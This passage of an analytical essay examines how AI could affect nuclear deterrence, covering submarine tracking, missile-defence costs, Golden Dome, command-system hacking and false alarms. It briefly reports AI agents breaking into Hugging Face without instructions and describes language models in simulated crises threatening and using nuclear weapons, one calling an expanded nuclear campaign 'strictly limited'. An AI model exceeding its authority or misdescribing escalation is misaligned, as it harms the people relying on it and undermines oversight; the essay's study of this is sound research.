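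Testing could not provide the confidence needed. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a government would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. It could test individual missiles and check some submarine tracks in peacetime, and photographs of ports might show how many submarines were at sea. But, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani both pointed out, it could not test the whole attack in advance. It also could not test how the rival would react once the war had begun.

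Leaders might still trust the system too much. Horowitz describes how people sometimes overestimate a technology early in its development. A government might attack because its AI had found every submarine in a year of exercises, even if the rival had been holding back its best countermeasures for a real war.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani were less confident about what would happen if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They said the outcome would depend on whether AI improved a state's weapons and intelligence faster than its rivals could adapt. Satellites, sensors and missile defences take time to build, and rivals can see many of them. But if the United States suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects, the change could be invisible. China might not know that its launchers needed better cover until it was too late. However, a government whose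 system was only a few weeks old would have had little time to test it.

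## Could AI make missile defence good enough to matter?

In Pimpale's scenario, missile defences have to stop the warheads that survive a disarming strike. No country has defences that good today. The United States protects its territory from intercontinental missiles with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each with about a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to about 96 per cent if their failures are independent, but then there are only enough interceptors for 11 warheads. Russia's system covers only Moscow, and China has no publicly known national system.

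### Stages of interception

A defender can try to hit a missile while its engines are burning, or hit its warheads while they coast through space or fall back through the atmosphere.

| Stage | Time available | Advantage for the defender | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | up to about 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and one hit can destroy every warhead on the missile | The interceptor must already be close to the launch site |
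| Midcourse | about 20 minutes | A few bases can protect a continent | Light decoys coast alongside the warheads |
| Terminal | under 30 seconds | Air slows the decoys and exposes the warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

In the 1960s American engineers developed the Sprint missile to intercept warheads in the terminal stage of their flight. It reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries. The cost helped to end the plan to cover the whole country.

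### What better software could do

Suppose 200 warheads are approaching and the defender fires two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, 4 per cent of the warheads survive both shots, so eight get through. This takes 400 interceptors. If each warhead travels with ten decoys that look exactly like it, there are 2,200 objects to shoot at, and the defender needs 4,400 interceptors to get the same result.

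AI could reduce that number by telling warheads from decoys. The defender would then fire only at objects its software classified as warheads.

| Objects classified correctly | Interceptors fired | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot tell them apart | 4,400 | 8 |
| 95% | 580 | 18 |
| 99% | 436 | 10 |

Software might use small differences in temperature, shape or spin to tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which burns off a little of its surface. The puff of vapour would push a light decoy slightly off course but would hardly move a heavy warhead. The attacker can make this harder by hiding warheads inside balloons identical to the empty ones used as decoys. It can also keep its best decoys out of flight tests, so that the defender's AI has no examples to learn from.

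Better tracking would help interceptors steer. If it raised each interceptor's chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent, only two of the 200 warheads would get through instead of eight. AI could also assign interceptors more efficiently. At the original 80 per cent, if the defender had time to fire once at each warhead, check the results and fire again only at the 40 survivors, it would need 240 interceptors instead of 400.

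### Pimpale's argument about cost

In a June 2026 article, Pimpale expects AI to make the largest difference before a war, by making weapons cheaper to design and build. He starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which has long favoured the side with the missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its opponent. A country with a large AI lead could automate most of the engineering and paperwork behind its weapons, while its rival's costs stayed the same. If its interceptors then cost $100,000 each, it would spend a tenth as much as its rival, which would fall further behind by building more missiles.

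In this example, interceptors would have to become a hundred times cheaper. But Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Equal prices would still leave the defender behind, because it has to fire more than one interceptor at each missile. If a missile carries *w* warheads with *d* indistinguishable decoys each, and the defender fires *k* interceptors of price *c* at every object, stopping the missile costs

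*c* × *k* × *w* × (1 + *d*).

The table applies this to a $1 million missile with one warhead, assuming two shots at each target. The last column uses the 95 per cent accuracy from the earlier example, which lets a few more warheads through.

| Price of an interceptor | No decoys | Ten decoys, indistinguishable | Ten decoys, 95% classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | $220 million | $29 million |
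| $1 million | $2 million | $22 million | $2.9 million |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $2.2 million | $290,000 |

The defender never comes out ahead with a tenfold cut. With a hundredfold cut it does, unless the decoys work. (Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars, so only the ratios in this example matter.)

The follower's costs would probably fall too. If AI cut the cost of the leader's interceptors from $10 million to $1 million and the cost of the follower's missiles from $1 million to $200,000, an interceptor would still cost five times as much as a missile. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the follower stays far behind for as long as both sides are building.

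### What the company accounts show

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two satellite launch companies. He argues that most of their spending pays for mental work.

| Type of spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Finance, legal work, sales and administration | 21–22% |
| Building and launching rockets | 31–51% |

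If AI eliminated the costs in the first two rows, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, a cut by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, building and launching would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper, and for a hundredfold cut, 97 or 98 per cent cheaper.

Pimpale replies that building rockets also involves a lot of mental work, including quality control and manufacturing engineering, and that the prices of purchased parts cover the suppliers' own research. His example is a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Savings like this make a tenfold cut in cost believable for some products.

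However, the two companies are a poor model for mass production because they launch few rockets, so the price of each one has to cover a large share of their research. A $1 billion research programme adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor if a country builds 100, but only $10,000 if it builds 100,000. Large orders could therefore make interceptors much cheaper without any AI lead, and would leave less research cost per interceptor for AI to cut. Pimpale also cites a study that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, but exposure measures how much of the work AI might affect, not how far prices would fall.

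Pimpale's estimate for ground-based interceptors has a similar limit. He thinks AI could cut the price of one from about $70 million to $3 million. But each now sits in its own silo, which costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make digging and concrete cheaper. An interceptor with its silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold cut. He proposes keeping many interceptors together in batteries instead. He also suspects that a company like SpaceX could build the present interceptor for about a quarter of its price without AI, so part of the saving would come from better contracting.

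### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting a missile during the boost stage avoids the decoy problem, because the missile has not released its decoys yet. Interceptors in orbit could do this over enemy territory. But they keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile.

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimated how many satellites this would take. In a simplified version of their method, an interceptor with speed *v* can reach a missile if it is within *v* × (*T* − *r*), where *T* is how long the missile burns and *r* is the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor. Dividing the Earth's surface by the area of that circle gives the number of satellites needed to keep one in range:

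4*R*² / (*v*² × (*T* − *r*)²),

where *R* is the Earth's radius. The table assumes interceptors that travel at 4 km a second, the speed that Stein and colleagues consider most feasible.

| Missile | Released after 45 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older liquid-fuelled, burns for 245 seconds | 250 | 220 | 190 |
| Solid-fuelled, burns for 190 seconds | 480 | 400 | 330 |
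| Fast-burning, burns for 100 seconds | 3,350 | 2,070 | 1,400 |

AI could shorten the release time, but a rival could more than offset the gain by building faster-burning missiles. Cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 reduces the number of satellites needed against a solid-fuelled missile by about a sixth. If the rival switches to fast-burning missiles, the number then rises more than fourfold. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, estimated in 1990 that such a missile need be only 5 per cent heavier than an ordinary one. A 15-second release also leaves no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

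Pimpale proposes 100,000 orbiting interceptors to defend against a submarine that survived a first strike. This number is reasonable, since a submarine with 16 fast-burning missiles would require about 66,000 satellites if the defender wanted two shots at each missile and 30 seconds to release them.

His price is much harder to accept. He estimates that the constellation would cost about $20 billion, half for launches and half for interceptors at $100,000 each. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million per interceptor, based on American plans from around 1990, and thought even that was unrealistically low. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed $22 million per satellite in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). At that price, 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion. Air resistance also brings the satellites down after about five years, so the owner must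 replace about a fifth of them every year.

The leader might accept losing the cost exchange if it could still afford the shield. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford one at Pimpale's prices. But he allows three to five years for construction, and he doubts that factories could produce so many interceptors on schedule. He also accepts that nobody could hide a constellation this large, so a rival would have time to respond.

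### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The current plan has a much narrower first stage, which El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* describes as connecting existing systems to stop a small attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

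General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) priced a system that matched Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's design includes 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with the missiles they already have. Guetlein answered that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate that reaches $3.6 trillion.

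He may be right, because he has not committed himself to interceptors in space. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him telling lawmakers, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production." The CBO's figures do not refute Pimpale's forecast either, since it concerns the mid-2030s, but they show that prices would have to fall 220-fold, from $22 million to $100,000, for it to come true.

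Development is at an early stage. The Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). By early December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several other companies from the competition after they missed its first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Interfax-Ukraine (*Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів*). SpaceX still works on other parts of Golden Dome. A new ground-based interceptor passed two tests in the summer after motor problems delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

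Funding is also uncertain. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, nearly all of it through a separate budget bill. A Senate committee offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In early December the separate bill appeared to have reached a dead end, as Defense Daily reported in *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

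### How an attacker could beat the shield

An attacker's simplest response is to build more missiles and put them close together. In the CBO's design, every extra missile launched at the same time from the same area requires 780 more satellites. Even at Pimpale's prices, these would cost about $156 million, more than most missiles cost. The attacker could also launch cheap rockets without warheads to use up the interceptors.

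Missiles can release their warheads sooner. Most missiles with multiple warheads carry them on a single vehicle, called a bus, which releases them one by one after the engines stop. If each warhead has its own small engine instead, an interceptor that arrives after they separate can destroy only one of them. Russia tested this design in 2017.

Attackers could also use manoeuvring weapons such as hypersonic glide vehicles. These separate from their rocket and steer through the upper atmosphere, so midcourse interceptors can't predict their path. But they are heavy, and according to Pimpale, Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three gliders. An orbiting interceptor could also hit the rocket before the glider separates.

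The attacker could target the missile defences themselves. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbiting interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Today's anti-satellite missiles are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study, but an attacker would only have to destroy enough interceptors to open a gap for its missiles. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long made this objection to interceptors in space. She has also argued that an attacker able to build a long-range missile could build decoys good enough to fool midcourse defences. AI might help defenders deal with decoys, but it would do less to protect orbiting interceptors, because satellites follow predictable orbits.

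Interceptors in space could not stop two of the weapons Russia is developing. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to explode off an enemy coast, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range. Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat, because nobody has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and the sensors that find submarines might find it too. A first strike might also destroy the submarines that carry it. He allows that Russia could place some Poseidons on the seabed in advance, which would let it retaliate even if those submarines were destroyed.

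### Why a partial shield matters most after a first strike

A missile defence that would be nearly useless against a full attack could stop most of the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and fires two at every warhead until it runs out. The table compares an attack using all of Russia's roughly 1,600 missile warheads with retaliation using the 5 per cent that might survive a very successful first strike.

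| | Warheads launched | Warheads intercepted | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia launches first | 1,600 | 96 | about 1,500 |
| Russia retaliates after a first strike | 80 | 77 | 3 |

The shield stops 6 per cent of the warheads in the first case and 96 per cent in the second. An American government could sincerely describe it as protection against small attacks, but Russian planners would still see it as most useful to a country that intended to strike first.

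Decoys could restore most of the deterrent. If each of the 80 surviving warheads had ten indistinguishable decoys, the defender would face 880 objects with only 200 interceptors. It would do best to fire one interceptor at each of 200 objects, and about 65 warheads would still get through. Telling warheads from decoys may therefore be the most destabilising thing AI could do for missile defence, because it would be most valuable against a small retaliation.

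### Russian and Chinese responses

Russia and China warned in a joint statement in May 2025 that Golden Dome could provoke an arms race, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). Much of their response predates Golden Dome. In the 1980s Soviet scientists planned to counter American interceptors in space with an "asymmetric response" that combined attacks on the satellites with more and better missiles. Stein and colleagues report that Chinese officials later said they would do the same.

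Vladimir Putin unveiled Sarmat, Poseidon and Burevestnik in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. Russia successfully tested Sarmat in May 2026, and Putin has suggested that it could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding sensors that mostly face north. Russia has also given at least five of its mobile missile divisions lasers that can dazzle satellites, and senior American officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Such a weapon could disable much of a satellite constellation, along with other satellites uninvolved in the war.

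China may also be developing space-based interceptors. In late October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired one at a missile launched from the ground, according to *China Conducts Rare Space-Based Missile Interception Test Using Shiyan-33*, Head Topics' summary of a Straits Times report. The Pentagon declined to comment. One satellite is very far from a missile shield, but the test suggests that China, like the United States, intends to develop this technology.

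Neither country can delay its response until it knows how well Golden Dome works, because new silos and submarines take years to build. Planners in both countries have to prepare now for the best missile defence the United States might have in the 2030s, including one that AI has made much cheaper.

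## What could AI do to nuclear warning and command?

Lalwani listed three ways to defeat retaliation. Disabling a rival's command and communications is the only one that might not require new satellites, warheads or interceptors, so a government with an AI lead could attempt it sooner than the other two. AI could also make nuclear war more likely without any such attack, if states build it into their own warning and command systems and it misleads them in a crisis.

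American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: maintaining the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that a huge number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. Shanahan says no existing simulation can capture how all these systems would behave in a real crisis.

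### Cutting the line to the weapons

AI-aided hacking worries analysts because all five functions rely on software, and AI models have become much better at finding flaws in it. An attacker might blind a warning sensor, delay an order or make leaders doubt what their screens show. The United States is replacing much of its old command equipment, and some proposals would add commercial systems, and any flaws in them, to the new network.

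How much an interruption matters depends on the weapon. Delaying the launch of a missile in a silo by half an hour could be as bad as destroying it, because the attacker's warheads would land in the meantime. A submarine can wait for weeks, so to prevent it from retaliating, the attacker would have to keep it cut off until it ran out of food, or find and sink it.

Nuclear powers make it difficult to block their orders by sending them in several ways. The United States can send orders by landline or on various radio frequencies, depending on the weapon. If an attacker can block any one channel on 95 per cent of days, the chance that no order reaches a submarine with only one channel in two weeks is about 49 per cent (0.95^14). With three independent channels, the chance falls to 12 per cent (0.95^42). An attacker could improve these odds by bombing transmitters or by finding one flaw that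 all three channels share, so it helps to build the channels differently.

Some of the equipment is also old and isolated. Until 2019, one of the American systems for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. A hacker cannot reach such a machine over the internet and would need an insider or access to its parts. An AI trained on modern software would also have seen few examples of it. But old equipment has weaknesses too, since few engineers still understand it and its makers may no longer repair it.

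The attacker also has no reliable way to rehearse. It could practise on a copy of the rival's network, but it would have to guess at the parts it had never seen, and a trial on the real network might reveal the intrusion. A routine update could also remove the attacker's access the day before the war. Even a successful attack might not last, since Ukraine took only days to replace the satellite links that Russian hackers disabled in 2022. In a nuclear war, a recovery that quick would come too late to save the missiles in silos, but submarines could still receive orders to retaliate.

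### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Some states have arranged for retaliation even if nobody is left to order it. A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. These *letters of last resort* stay in a safe on board, and a commander opens one only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Their contents are secret, but the choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an allied navy and leaving the decision to the commander. The crew can fire without a code from London.

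The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order in flight. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may have reduced the pressure to launch quickly, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait.

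Both arrangements weaken the case for attacking a rival's leaders or communications. An attacker that knocked out command in London would not have disarmed Britain, and might have caused the letters to be opened. But both arrangements also raise the risk of retaliation by mistake. A British commander has time to check whether the country still exists, while an automatic system can make only the checks its designers thought of.

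### When conventional and nuclear forces share networks

An attack on command systems could also start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and some military communications satellites carry orders to both conventional and nuclear forces. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack these satellites to weaken American conventional forces. American leaders would see their nuclear warning and communications failing and have to decide whether this was a side effect of the conventional war or the start of a nuclear attack.

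Horowitz thinks fear of conventional defeat is not enough to undermine deterrence, because nuclear war plans already allow for such a defeat. But he accepts that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces complicate this, since they put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war.

Cyberattacks make the problem worse because the victim often cannot tell what an intruder is there to do. Someone reading messages on a command network may look the same as someone preparing to shut it down. If the intruder is an AI agent, the attacker may not know what it will do either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without instructions from anyone. If a government sent similar agents into a rival's air-defence network, they might follow a connection into a nuclear one. If the rival noticed, it could conclude that a disarming strike was near and that it had become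 safer to fire than to wait.

### The night of the false alarm

A machine came close to causing a nuclear war well before modern AI. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre outside Moscow received an alert, at the system's highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack at once, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead. According to Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile.

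Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and could fail, and he thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, so it is impossible to know how close the world came to war. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

His reasoning can be put in numbers. Let *r* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, before any alarm, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

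*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

The table uses invented values for a quiet day and for a severe crisis.

| | Chance of attack before the alarm | Alarm is real, if a false one comes every 1,000 days | Alarm is real, if a false one comes every 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

Even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm on a quiet day would still almost certainly be false, though the same alarm in a crisis would look almost certainly real. When a system reports a "94 per cent" chance of attack, that figure therefore depends on an assumption about how likely war was before the alarm, which the system cannot reliably estimate. An officer who already believed war was coming could make the mistake Petrov avoided and treat a false alarm as real.

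Such a system would also be hard to train. Horowitz points out that there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to rely on simulated ones. An enemy could also hack the system or feed it false signals. Austin Long, one of the scholars who studied the tracking of Soviet submarines, is less worried. In an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that the American warning system is already highly automated and that AI could combine its infrared and radar data with records of past missile launches. He expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest.

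Records of past launches should help AI recognise a missile, the task Soviet satellites failed at in 1983. Those records would help it much less in judging whether several hundred signals amounted to an attack while satellites were failing and hackers were inside the network.

### Trusting the machine too much

A person in charge protects against such errors only if that person is willing to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. Horowitz describes experiments in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. On a monitoring task, those people did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

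In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes the shootdowns partly to false confidence in the software that classified aircraft as friendly or hostile.

A good warning system could make the bias worse. Officers learn to doubt a system when it regularly gives false alarms, so one who has seen none in 20 years may have forgotten that it can be wrong. A military that trusted its software might also employ fewer officers to check it. Horowitz and a colleague, Lauren Kahn, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to be overconfident in it, so training should help. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust might be useful in detecting a missile attack.

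### Would faster warning give leaders more time?

The best argument for AI in warning systems is that it could give leaders more time to think. Suppose a submarine near the coast fires a missile that will land in ten minutes. If detecting and assessing it takes five minutes and sending an order takes three, the leader has two minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to two minutes, the leader has five. Horowitz suggests that the extra time could ease the pressure to launch hastily in response to a false warning.

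The extra minutes help only if the government gives them to the leader to decide. It could instead use them to fire sooner, or lose them when its rival builds faster missiles. At the Federation's meeting in February 2026, one panelist said that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can itself prevent war, because diplomatic messages and other human contacts take time. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense is trying to speed up its use of AI generally.

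These views are compatible, since a state could speed up detection without speeding up the decision. This is easiest for a state whose submarines would survive an attack, because it doesn't have to decide before the first warhead lands. A state that depends on silos has to use any extra time before the silos are destroyed.

### From a binder to an adviser

AI could also enter nuclear decision-making through a series of small changes. Long illustrates this with the American president's "Black Book", a binder of reference material for making a nuclear decision quickly. A designer could put the same pages on a tablet and then link them to other databases. Later versions might predict what the president was looking for and display it unprompted. The last step would be software that recommended a course of action, with arguments for and against, as a human adviser does. Long thinks each step might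 be reasonable but probably adds risk.

Long considers planning one of the safer uses of AI, though maintenance and logistics are safer still. An American intelligence agency already uses machine learning to sort satellite images, which planners use to choose both nuclear and conventional targets. He thinks this may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Using AI to reassign missiles during a nuclear war would be much more dangerous, for example when one missile failed at launch and another had to cover its target.

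Shanahan worries most about AI that isn't considered part of nuclear systems. An intelligence officer might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's conventional forces, and the summary might end up in a nuclear briefing with no label showing that AI wrote it. If three agencies had used the same model, the president might think three independent sources agreed. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, but this would be hard to enforce once such tools are as common as word processors.

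### What is in use now

Public evidence suggests that AI is used in peripheral parts of American nuclear command but does not make launch decisions. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that participants at its meeting regarded AI as already part of some NC3 components. These accounts conflict partly because definitions of NC3 vary. AI is already involved if choosing targets from satellite images counts as nuclear planning, but there is much less public evidence of its use if NC3 means only the systems that carry warnings and orders.

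Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mentioned some work on protecting NC3 from hackers, but they said the department was concentrating on intelligence, conventional planning and office work, and had used AI to support operations in Iran. If Shanahan is right about indirect influence, the conventional work may also affect nuclear decisions.

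Much less is known about the other nuclear powers. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but we can infer little from this about what AI, if any, either country puts into the systems that inform those humans.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders do come to rely on AI for advice, what it recommends will matter. Researchers have tried to find out what it would recommend by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

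GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training made a large difference.

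In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a government's survival and mutual fear of a first strike. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

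At least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons in every game. The table gives the share of each model's games in which that model went further. *Tactical* weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, and *strategic* ones are for threatening an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
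| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 7 per cent is a single case, because each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne also programmed random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen severe actions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

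Nuclear threats and attacks usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most with circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to every other model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. On the last turn of one game with a deadline, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

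### What the games can show

These results do not predict what a government would do. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a president would have human advisers and allies, and a country to protect. Payne's game always had a winner, even after nuclear attacks. A player facing defeat at a deadline had little reason not to gamble, whereas a real government can lose a dispute and survive. Payne also told the models what kind of leader they were playing, and described one as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from playing the role.

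Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but no humans played it, so his results cannot show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether prompts in another language, such as Japanese, might draw on cultural associations that make models more restrained.

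The games are more useful as a warning about testing. An official who had tried GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but a nuclear crisis is likely to involve deadlines. GPT-5.2 also described its last move as "strictly limited", and a leader short of time and inclined to trust the software might accept that description without asking how the enemy would interpret several nuclear explosions.

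### Which states will take the risk?

In Horowitz's view, states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. A state that expects its submarines to survive an attack gains little from an automatic launch system and has a lot to lose from an accident. But a state may decide that automation is the smaller risk if it fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

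Several cases fit this pattern. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear systems, and the air force planned a crew for its new B-21 bomber partly because the plane would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has been developing the nuclear drone Poseidon and has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. North Korea, which has a small arsenal and fears an attack on its leaders, passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers its command system.

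But Russia fits this argument poorly, because it has one of the largest and most varied arsenals in the world. By most measures its second strike is safer than Britain's, which relies only on submarines. The argument can still explain Russia's behaviour if it is about how safe leaders *feel*. That is hard to measure separately from what they build, though, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that a state must lack confidence because it has built something risky.

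A state's type of government may also explain its interest in automation. Long points out that the Soviet Union had no clear line of succession and little trust between its political leaders and its officers, so it preferred relying on a machine to delegating authority. The United States had a clear line of succession and trusted its officers, so it delegated to commanders at times and planned for the survival of its civilian leadership. Horowitz also expects autocrats to like automation, because it makes them less dependent on people who might disobey or plot coups. Russia and North Korea are both autocratic and fearful of attack, so we can't tell from their cases whether autocracy or fear matters more.

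China may be a better test. Horowitz's main argument suggests that China will become more cautious as its second strike becomes more secure, while the argument about autocrats suggests that its autocratic government will automate more. The evidence so far is mixed, since China has endorsed human control but also appears to be building a launch-on-warning system. Horowitz says it is too early for strong claims about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

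Automation might also appeal to a weaker state that wants to make its threats believable. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because leaders have less chance to change their minds.

If Horowitz is right, a large AI lead could be dangerous for the country that has it. Better tracking of launchers and submarines, and missile defences to intercept whatever survived a first strike, would make its rival less confident that it could retaliate, even if the leader never intended to attack. The rival could respond by automating its warning systems or giving local commanders authority to launch. The safety of the leader's cities would then depend on how well its rival, with weaker AI, had built those systems.

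## Would a state that is falling behind attack first?

A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear forces could also act before the threat arrives. An attack is *preventive* if the attacker strikes now because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Bertrand Russell's 1945 proposal to threaten war while only the United States had the bomb was preventive in this sense. A state that is ahead but expects rivals to catch up has the same reason to act early as a state that expects to fall further behind.

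### Why a promise isn't enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight at all. War damages both sides, so if they roughly agree on who would win, they could divide whatever is in dispute accordingly and avoid that damage.

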